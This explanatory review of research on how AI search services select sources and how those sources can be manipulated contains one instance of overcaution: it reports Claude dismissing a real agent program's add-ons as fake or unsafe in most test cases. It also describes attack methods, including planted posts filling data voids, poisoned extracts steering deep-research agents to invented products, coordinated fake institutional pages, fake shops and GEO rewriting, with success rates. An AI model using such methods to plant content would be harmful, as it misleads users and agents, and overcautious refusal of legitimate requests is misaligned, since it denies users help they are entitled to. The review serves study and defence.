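Candidate retrieval then picks out pages that might match the query. A long-established method, BM25, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. Newer methods convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare those, so a page about "physicians" can match a query about "doctors". Both approaches measure how relevant a page is to the query but not whether it is credible.

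Publishers' settings also affect what the search system can use. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, although Google's ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned every one of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a control that publishers can use to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and search-based answers.

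Reranking puts the candidates in order. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) lists diversity, recency and personalisation, besides relevance and authority, among the influences on ordinary rankings. In Grossman and colleagues' tests, switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered the overlap between two AI Overviews from 0.69 to 0.53, while switching between New Jersey and Texas barely changed it. Search companies don't publish how much weight they give each signal.

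The system may then pass on only an extract, which it commonly also picks for relevance. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, moved a 512-token window down each page and kept the passage whose embedding best matched the question. Such a passage can easily leave out an author's credentials, a correction or a list of references. The model chooses which pages to open and cite, but only from what the system passes on.

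### How AI search differs from ordinary search

AI search services cite very different pages from those in ordinary results. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google and compared its ordinary first page, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The average similarity between AI Overviews and the ordinary results was 0.18, about the same as for two lists of ten pages that share three. Between AI Overviews and Gemini it was only 0.11, although both come from Google and use related models. Two runs of the same query on AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.66, so random variation doesn't explain these figures.

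Results also differ between ordinary search engines. On 100 queries, the rank-biased overlap between Google and Bing was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. An agent may therefore rely on different sites if its developer changes search provider, even if the model stays the same.

Many of the cited sites rank low for the user's question or don't appear in the ordinary results at all. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 and found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from its top 100. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put the top-ten figure at 52%, using trending queries from spring 2026. They conclude that AI Overviews select sources by a different mechanism from the ordinary ranking. But Google's query fan-out could produce much of the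 gap, because a page that ranks 200th for the user's question may rank first for one of the related searches.

Whether AI search narrows the range of sites depends on what it is compared with. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 100 most cited sites received 57% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the 100 most frequent sites on the accompanying first pages of search results received 72% of the links. Those pages averaged about 32 links, half of them to social media, forums and video sites, which helps explain why the links were so concentrated.

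In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared how concentrated citations and visits were among news outlets. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. It is 10,000 if one outlet gets everything and 1,000 if ten outlets share equally. In the median country, citations were 1.2 (Grok) to 2.1 (Gemini) times as concentrated as visits. Some of this extra concentration may be unavoidable, since an answer cites only a few sources. The data also come from a commercial firm whose questions lean towards English and the United States.

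News makes up a small part of what AI search cites. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that 9% of 366,087 citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models went to news sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations. Among the 25 most cited sites, government domains received 33% of the citations, academic sites 15% and social media 9%. About two fifths of the government share went to PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers, so part of that share reflects reliance on journals. Kirsten and colleagues found that GPT-4o relied heavily on company sites and encyclopedias, and less on social media and forums, which supplied up to 35% of results in other systems,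 including Google's ordinary search.

The mix of cited sources changes with the topic and language of the question. Xu and colleagues found that social media, forums and video sites received 11% of AI Overviews' citations on health and 19% on entertainment. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that, for medical questions, commercial health publishers appeared more often in AI Overviews' citations than in Google's ordinary results, and government health services appeared less often. Carragher and Carley found that state-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own outlets for questions in its national language, but 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference.

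Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more reliable on average than the full first page of ordinary results, but about as reliable as the first three results. On Lin and colleagues' reliability scores, AI Overviews averaged 0.73 and the full first page averaged 0.62. The first three results averaged 0.75, compared with 0.74 for AI Overviews on the same queries. The scores cover only 60% of the AI citations and 49% of the first-page links. On questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

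### From citation to influence

A cited page may not have shaped the answer. Hours before a boxing match in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, reported that result.

*Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that, relative to their share of citations, Wikipedia was over-represented in the text of AI Overviews by 5 percentage points, while social media and forums were under-represented by 22 points. Citation counts would therefore overstate the influence of a forum such as Reddit and understate Wikipedia's.

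Parts of an answer may not come from any of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and conflicted with each other on 1.4%, while 7.0% were missing from the pages. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers left out social media pages, which might have supported some claims. In other cases, Google seems to have taken current figures, such as temperatures, from live data feeds while citing a weather site.

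Wan and colleagues studied what makes a model's answer agree with one web page over another. They collected real pages that disagreed on yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one passage from each side. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then edited the passages. Stylistic edits, such as adding scientific references, had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, date from 2023.

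The models saw no web addresses, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have weighed a page's publisher. Ignoring added references may be sensible for a model that can't open them, but believing a page more because it restates the question is harder to defend.

Experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Ahdritz and Kleiman showed that newer models respond to visible signs of credibility, such as the name of a government office or of *Britannica*. But unlike Wan and colleagues, neither group tested relevance against credibility, so relevance may still outweigh credibility in newer models.

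### When AI-written pages fill the pool

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for errors in the detection software. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. AI search may encounter more of these pages than ordinary search does, because it draws more on obscure sites. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the top result in ordinary search came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53% of queries. The first source came from one of those sites for 40% of queries in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini.

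Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how a growing share of AI-written pages affects retrieval. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten web pages from Google and added up to 20 AI-written pages, one at a time. In one version, a small OpenAI model combined the original pages into articles designed to rank well in search. In the other, it wrote articles without the originals and replaced facts with plausible false ones. Either BM25 or a language model then ranked the pages, and a language model answered from the top ten. The table shows the results once AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool.

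| AI-written pages | Ranked by | AI-written share of top ten | AI-written share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to rank well | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68% |
| Designed to rank well | Language model | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Containing false facts | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 66% |
| Containing false facts | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68% |

If AI-written pages ranked no better or worse than the others, they would fill about 67% of the top ten. The articles designed to rank well filled about 80%. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level of 68%, perhaps because these articles were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%). Yu and colleagues warn that stable accuracy can hide a loss of diversity. Twenty articles assembled from the same ten pages may look like independent sources that agree.

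The language model kept almost all the false articles out of the top ten, but this is weak evidence that their credibility affected its ranking. BM25, which only matches words, also ranked them low, so they were probably less relevant as well as false. The questions also come from a public collection released in 2016, so many of the answers may have been in the language model's training data.

The four services already cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 pages that the services had cited and could extract text from 19,154 of them. The detection program Pangram classed 16% of these as AI-generated. Pages it flagged made up about 28% of Copilot's citations but only 7% of ChatGPT's. Of the flagged pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most cited sites.

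Pangram made no mistakes when the researchers tested it on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion in the audit and never mislabelled human writing, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23%. Both assumptions are uncertain, because people may have written some of the 105 articles, and a test on 200 human texts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. The corrected figure is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the whole web, so the audit gives no clear sign that AI search favours AI-written pages. The researchers did not check whether those pages were accurate.

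### Separating the model's preference from the search engine's

The number of times an agent cites a site doesn't show how often the model cites that site when the search engine returns it. Suppose an agent cites a site in 6 out of 100 answers. The search engine may have returned the site for 60 of the questions, with the model citing it one time in ten. Or it may have returned the site for only 6 questions, with the model citing it every time.

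Citations from real services can also mislead about what a model trusts. The publishers' own settings explain why Reuters and the BBC are absent from Gemini's citations, though their absence could look like distrust. Yang compared models' news citations using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (identical citation shares). Models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, while models from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Yet in controlled experiments, models from different companies tend to favour similar sources when they see the same options. Differences between the companies' search systems therefore probably cause much of the gap, though Yang's data can't confirm this.

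A record of the search results shows whether the model passed over a site or never received it. Outsiders can get such records for only some services. In the tests for *What Drives AI Citations?*, OpenAI's developer interface returned the queries and the ranked results, while Google's returned the queries and the sources used but no ranked list.

Even a complete record doesn't fully separate the two causes. The model writes the queries, so if it prefers official sites, it could search for them by name. The reranker may also be a language model with source preferences of its own. Experiments that keep the results fixed and change only the site names avoid both problems, but they can't measure how much the model's preference affects citations in a live service.

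## Publishing through sites that agents already favour

Search engines and models both judge a page partly by its domain, but the owner of a domain doesn't always control what appears there. A newspaper's editors decide what it publishes, but on an open publishing platform such as Reddit or YouTube, any user's post carries the site's domain.

A site's record is an average over the people who have written for it so far, so it can mislead when a new writer has a reason to lie. Suppose ordinary members of a forum recommend a product 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. One recommendation then multiplies the odds that the product is good by 4, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the seller controls half of the accounts that discuss the product, and these always recommend it, an account picked at random will recommend a good product 90% of the time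 and a bad one 60% of the time. The multiplier falls to 1.5, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%. An agent that knows only the forum's past record will still be 80% confident.

### How open the most cited sites are

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten AI search services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The share of citations that went to the 20 most cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin.

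The services favoured different sites. The average Jaccard similarity between two services' top 20 domains was 0.2, equivalent to two lists of 20 sharing about seven domains. Some Chinese services heavily cited their parent company's sites. Baidu's sites made up 24.4% of the citations from its Wenxin service, almost 14 times their share on the other services. Baidu may be promoting its own sites, or its search system may have easier access to them.

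Between six and ten of each service's ten most cited domains let ordinary users publish. Ordinary users didn't necessarily write the cited pages, since a link to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's channel. To find out how hard it is for a newcomer to publish, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms connected with frequently or widely cited domains, and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account.

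Barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium on 15 of the 22 platforms. Posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay on 18. Reddit, which received 572 citations, was harder to post on. Anyone with an email address can join, but new accounts need to earn a reputation score before they can post freely, and moderators delete many posts. The researchers picked these platforms because AI search cites them, so these counts don't describe the web as a whole.

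### Posts with traceable details

Liu and colleagues then tested whether new posts on these platforms reach AI search. They published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine platforms. As markers, the articles contained invented names, phrases or figures that had not appeared in the services' answers or in web searches. A marker that later turned up in an answer almost certainly came from the articles.

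Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering concept. The articles on the other two topics did much worse. The rates in the table are measured from the day each service first cited an article on the topic, and exclude services that never cited one.

| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
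|---|---|---|---|
| An invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Over the whole week, counting all services and topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

The invented concept was a data void, because no other page discussed it. A service that searched for it could either use the planted articles or report that it had found nothing. Many pages already covered the question about programmers, and the planted articles appeared in far fewer answers to it. The topics also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't prove that competition from other pages caused this gap. The experiment is still much better evidence about new products and obscure subjects than about questions that many established sites have covered.

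Services also differed in how often they repeated what they cited. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented concept in 37% of its answers after first finding them, but never repeated a marker. ByteDance's Doubao repeated a marker in 66% of its answers.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a theme park, a bookshop and a soymilk stall, using three posts for each. Five services cited the posts about a typical subject, compared with eight in the first test. None cited the posts about a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name. Over a week, 32% of the 2,100 answers cited a post, compared with roughly 39% for the Cactus Gravity Protocol. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either test. Its citations were also the least concentrated of the ten services, but one service is too little evidence to tell whether the two facts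 are connected.

### Does the choice of site matter?

To compare publishing platforms, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made different claims. The researchers published one on a platform that AI search often cites and the other on a platform that it rarely or never cites. In all five pairs, the article on the favoured platform was the first to appear in an answer. The most successful of the less favoured platforms appeared only after 20 posts. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

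The favoured platforms gave the articles better access to AI search, but this doesn't show that the models trusted those platforms more. A search engine may take more than a week to index a new blog, so the models may never have received the articles published on one. In the live searches run by Song and colleagues, agents tended to choose other sites over Reddit and Medium when the results were equally good. Frequent citations of such platforms may therefore be due more to the search engine than to the model.

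Publishing more articles on one favoured site brought diminishing returns. An invented subject with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations across the ten services, while another with 20 articles received 128. Because a different subject was used for each number of articles, some of the difference may come from the subjects.

Deleting an article did not immediately remove it from AI search. The researchers took down the 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the articles about the invented concept throughout. AI search may therefore go on repeating a false post for a while after a moderator removes it.

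Businesses already sell this kind of placement. The researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, and within 28 minutes the vendor had placed 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. One purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that such a campaign can be very cheap. The vendor's accounts had a history of posts on unrelated subjects, which may have given them an advantage over the new accounts used in the barrier tests.

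### One altered page, many questions

A deep-research agent runs many searches and combines the results into a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often lead back to the same pages, so a single page may have more influence than the number of searches suggests. They gave three open-source research systems 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing antivirus software. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that the systems retrieved. In at least ten of the 11 groups, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. In one group, the same YouTube video came up for all 11 questions.

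The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each system and group, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often. Whenever the search engine returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its extract, recommending an invented product or business. No report named the invented product unless the system had received the altered extract, so the overall success rate is a simple product:

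*share of all reports naming the product = share of runs in which the altered extract came back × share of those runs in which the report named the product*

For the system Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 31%.

| System | Altered extract came back | Report then named the product | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

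The paper's abstract gives the rate as 38% to 51%, but this covers only runs in which the altered extract was retrieved. The relevant range for how often the attack would reach a user is 22% to 37%.

The results depended heavily on the subject. When STORM received an altered extract about an invented roadside-assistance service, every report recommended it, but none recommended an invented cryptocurrency promoted in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible. For weight-loss supplements, searches never returned the altered page, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

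Longer pages weakened the attack only a little. In another test, the systems received whole Reddit threads with the planted passage at the end, and the researchers altered three pages per group instead of one. The passage made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could have used it named the product.

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. The researchers responded by testing Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, most of them about compounds with little good evidence behind them. In 21.5% of runs the system received the planted text, and in 10% it recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

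These simulations leave out a difficult step for an attacker. A real post has to get past moderation, into the search engine's index and, for the main attack, into the short extract. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-written pages in this study, but it was one of the stricter platforms in the barrier tests by Liu and colleagues, who did not use it for their own articles. Neither study therefore shows that a newcomer's comment on Reddit would reach an agent. The research systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to fool.

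### Political questions

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, graded citations by how hard it is to publish at each source. Open platforms and self-published websites count as low-barrier, news organisations and companies as medium, and universities and governments as high. Political parties' own sites have separate categories. Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about the policies of 13 parties in the United States and Japan, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search.

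Low-barrier sources made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations in the United States and 17.2% in Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's in either country. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave their 176 questions to two commercial research agents. User-written sites received 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's.

Users who ask about a data void are still at risk even when the average is low. ChatGPT cited the planted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 35% of its answers once it had found them. An agent that prefers official sites may still fall back on an open platform when nothing else covers the question.

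Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation than opposition parties, because answers about them rely less on the party's own website. In the United States, 10.3% of GPT-5's citations for questions about the Republicans went to the party's own site, compared with 86.8% for questions about opposition parties. But this is weak evidence that the Republicans are easier to attack. News organisations and companies supplied most of the citations in Claude's and Gemini's answers about them, and placing a false story in a newspaper is much harder than posting on a forum. The four opposition parties also include the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties. Smaller parties get less press coverage, so an agent may have little to cite except their own sites.

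Telling the models that a user was progressive, conservative or new to politics made almost no difference to the kinds of sources they cited. Three of the paper's authors, including Mochizuki and Noguchi, work at QueryLift, a company in Tokyo.

### Borrowed names and addresses

An adversary can imitate a trusted source instead of posting on its site. Whether this works depends on how a model connects an outlet with its names and addresses. Khan and colleagues labelled the same stories with outlets' names, web addresses or X accounts, and many models ranked the outlets in much the same order with each type of label.

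The exceptions were addresses and account names that looked unlike the outlet's usual name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the outlet's name, but in only 53% when given its account name, @apfactcheck. That is close to the 50% expected if the label had no effect. The outlet's ordinary web address didn't cause the same drop.

A genuine account can therefore lose the benefit of its owner's reputation. These figures come from genuine names, so they don't show how much a counterfeit name could gain by resembling one. But an invented address improved a model's answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that a counterfeit could gain something from its wording alone.

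Large-scale imitation of news sites predates AI search. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite the Doppelganger operation, in which more than 700 fake news websites copied the designs of real media outlets. A page's appearance would be little help in detecting such copies.

A page can also combine one organisation's name with another's domain. Techlicious describes a case published by the security company Netcraft, in which someone asked Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo. The top result was a phishing page built to steal passwords. It was hosted on Google Sites, which lets users publish pages under Google's domain. It is unclear from this one example whether the bank's name, Google's domain or something else brought the page to the top.

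### When a website changes hands

Someone may also be able to buy a domain that agents already trust. It is unclear whether a trained model would still favour the domain after the sale, because nobody appears to have measured a model's preference for a domain before and after a change of owner.

The standing would probably last for some time. A model's weights don't change after training, so what it has learned about an address comes from text written before the sale. The closest evidence is the address-swapping test by Song and colleagues, in which a favoured address helped a text that the site hadn't published. A new owner's pages would also present an agent with unfamiliar content under a familiar address.

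Other parts of the system could react sooner. A search engine can lower a site's rank without retraining the model, and search companies have rules about expired domains. An agent that opens the page might notice that a medical journal's former site now sells vitamins. To test the inference, researchers could show a model new pages from sites that changed owners after its training data ends, with each page shown under both its real address and an unfamiliar one.

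### Fake shops and fake support contacts

If a real website has disappeared, scammers can imitate it without taking over a formerly trusted address. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT linked shoppers to copies of the websites of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, two British retailers. The copies took payment details and delivered nothing. Some of their addresses added a word such as "official" or "london" to the retailer's name.

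The scam-checking service Ask Silver found the links, and *The Guardian* published the finding in June 2026. Ask Silver pointed out that Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January and no longer had a website, although customers were probably still looking for it. This left a data void that the copies could fill. An Ask Silver representative also suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the data behind ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could also have found the copies through an ordinary web search.

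A larger test suggests that such links are fairly common. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the company Podqi, which *The Verge* first reported. Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, including where to buy them and which regional websites they had. It counted shops as risky if they impersonated a real retailer, traded under a defunct retailer's name or sold imitations. Risky shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's.

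Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of these answers, so the other two services rarely did. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports 6,795 answers in total. If Podqi divided these evenly among the services, about 9% of all answers showed a risky shop and about 5% recommended one.

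Risky shops appeared more often for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. A model's training data probably contains less about a small brand, so the model may be less able to recognise the genuine address. Regional sites may be hard to recognise because a genuine one can have a different address from the main site.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees these results. People use Ask Silver's service because they worry about scams. Podqi's percentages depend on its own judgement of which shops were risky. It also chose questions about where to buy particular brands, so the rates don't apply to shopping questions in general.

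Scammers have targeted customer support in a similar way. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language news report from September, describes Dark Sourcery, a campaign that Israeli experts identified. The scammers got fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into the answers that AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini give to people looking for customer support. A fake number may be harder to spot than a fake shop, because a phone number contains no brand name or domain to compare with the real one.

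## Imitating agreement and authority

An adversary who posts on a favoured site or copies a retailer's name is using someone else's reputation. Adversaries can also work without an existing reputation by imitating the signs of a well-supported claim, such as several sources that agree, an institutional author, or plenty of statistics and references.

### Repetition without new evidence

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether their 13 models treat a second source differently from one source that repeats itself. They gave the models a fictional fact from a government office, the kind of source the models favoured most, and a conflicting one from social media accounts, which ranked near the bottom. They then added support for the social media version in three ways.

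| Support for the social media version | Average change in the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6 points |

By the odds rule, repeating a table from the same account should change nothing, while a second account should count equally however it appears on the page. But all 13 models favoured the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. They still favoured the government office when the table appeared once under two names.

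Repetition could easily reverse the models' order of preference because the original preference was sometimes small. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 favoured the government office by only 3 points, while repetition shifted its answers by 33 points. Most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table shown once.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. But the models had to answer immediately from bare tables, so an agent that can reason and search further might do better.

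### When an agent endorses the claim

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) tested search agents built on 13 newer models. It measured endorsement, meaning that the final answer recommends the attacker's product or service. This is a stricter test than citation, because an agent can cite a page to warn against it.

In Chen and colleagues' threat model, an innocent user asks one of 44 questions about health, finance, law or consumer technology. The attacker can publish web pages but can't alter the search engine, control government sites or Wikipedia, or see the agent's instructions. The researchers assume the attacker has already got at least one page into the results for the agent's main query and closely related ones. Their software intercepted the agent's searches and replaced one or three of about ten saved Google results with invented pages, which they never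 put online.

Some attacks used material that readers seldom see, such as text hidden in a page's code or a search extract that didn't match the page. Their average success rates were between 0.3% and 2.4%. The more successful attacks imitated signs of credibility. One used a single page that seemed to come from an institution. Another used three pages of different kinds, such as an institution's site, a news report and a forum post, that agreed without mentioning each other. A third used a review that cited an institution's page and a forum post that cited both. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent endorsed the attacker's choice.

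| Model | One false institution | Three pages that agree | Chain of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The review and the forum post in the chain both rely on the institution's page, so a careful reader would give the chain less weight than three separate reports. Most agents, however, endorsed the target more often under the chain. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models need a sign of authority as well as agreement before they recommend something unfamiliar. The chain also made its institutional page more prominent, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Gemini 3 Flash seems to be an exception, but its two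 highest endorsement rates differ by only three questions.

When the chain failed to make the agent endorse the target, the agent's answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. Answers moved that far in about 3% of failed attacks that used hidden text or mismatched extracts, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 15%.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of invented pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the target 39% of the time with one page from the agreement attack, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times, or moving the invented pages down the list, made almost no difference.

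The lack of a repetition effect seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result. But Gemini 3 Flash is a newer model, it could search again, and it saw the repeated page among other results instead of choosing between two tables. It is also the only model that Chen and colleagues tested this way. It may ignore obvious copies, but it still can't tell whether the same author wrote three different-looking pages.

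### Why resistant models resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both did well, apparently for different reasons. Claude often flagged some results as looking coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and Chen and colleagues think it relied more on what it had learned in training.

A further test showed a weakness in each model's approach. The researchers asked the two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. When the results contained no invented pages, Claude dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly. When three invented pages praised an add-on that doesn't exist, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the command to install it. In similar tests on three agent platforms, GPT-5.4-mini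 accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini's low rate on the main questions is therefore poor evidence that it can detect false agreement. It may have known more about established products than about new software. Claude's record also looks less impressive if its rejections of real software count as errors.

These rates apply only when the invented pages reach the agent, so they overstate how often a real campaign would succeed. The same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the pages, judged the answers and took part as an agent. Another company's model gave identical judgements on a sample of the answers.

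### Rewriting a page to attract citations

Another way to influence a model is to reword a page, a form of generative engine optimization (GEO). Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a paper first posted in November 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes their experiment. Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to passages earlier in the answer.

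Adding quotations raised the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% comes from the quotation result, since 27.2 is about 41% more than 19.3.

The model had already received the page, so the 40% gain does not mean that 40% more people will see it. Pages also gained at each other's expense. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references, pages ranked fifth gained 115% while those ranked first lost 30%. They also tested Perplexity, where the largest gain on this measure was 22%, but they uploaded the texts as files instead of having Perplexity search for them.

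Later tests found that the gains often fail to transfer. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on six kinds of material, from news to video games, and measured how early the model cited the page. Martinez reports that only three of 54 combinations of method and material brought a significant improvement, and none of those three involved answering questions. A page's position in the model's input mattered more than most rewrites. Puerto and colleagues also found that the average gain shrank as more pages adopted the same method. Their work shows that the first results are a poor guide to other tasks, but it doesn't show that those results were wrong, because it used a different measure.

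A rewrite can also make a page harder to find. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a search system over about 171,000 web pages and reran the search after each rewrite. According to Martinez, rewriting the main text made a page 16% less likely to reach the final ten results and 6% less likely to earn a citation. The experiment could hardly have shown that rewriting helps a page reach the results, because Kim and colleagues chose only pages that had already reached the model. But it shows that experiments without the search step can miss losses.

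### Tests on live services

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of one product. All six had the same specifications, but one kept the original wording and five were rewritten by different methods. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok opened the pages and ranked the versions. If wording had no effect, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

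One method, CORE, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. The version with added statistics came first for only 5% to 11%, although it ranked above the original on average. CORE had an advantage because Kong and colleagues had revised its text using ChatGPT's rankings of these products. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the texts directly, usually put CORE's version last and most often chose the original.

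The results also varied with the order of the list. On Gemini, with all prices equal, CORE won for 83% of brands when the researchers shuffled the list, but for only 29% when CORE came first and 24% when it came last. Position alone can't easily explain that pattern, so something else about the service may have changed between runs. The researchers also gave the services the pages' addresses, so even this live test doesn't show whether a search would have found the pages.

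There is little evidence that optimization brings a site more visitors. Martinez describes one website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimized some pages, but visits to the unaltered pages also grew 3.5-fold. A statistical analysis estimated that the changes increased visits 1.8-fold, but a check using a made-up starting date did not rule out chance.

### Where optimization becomes deception

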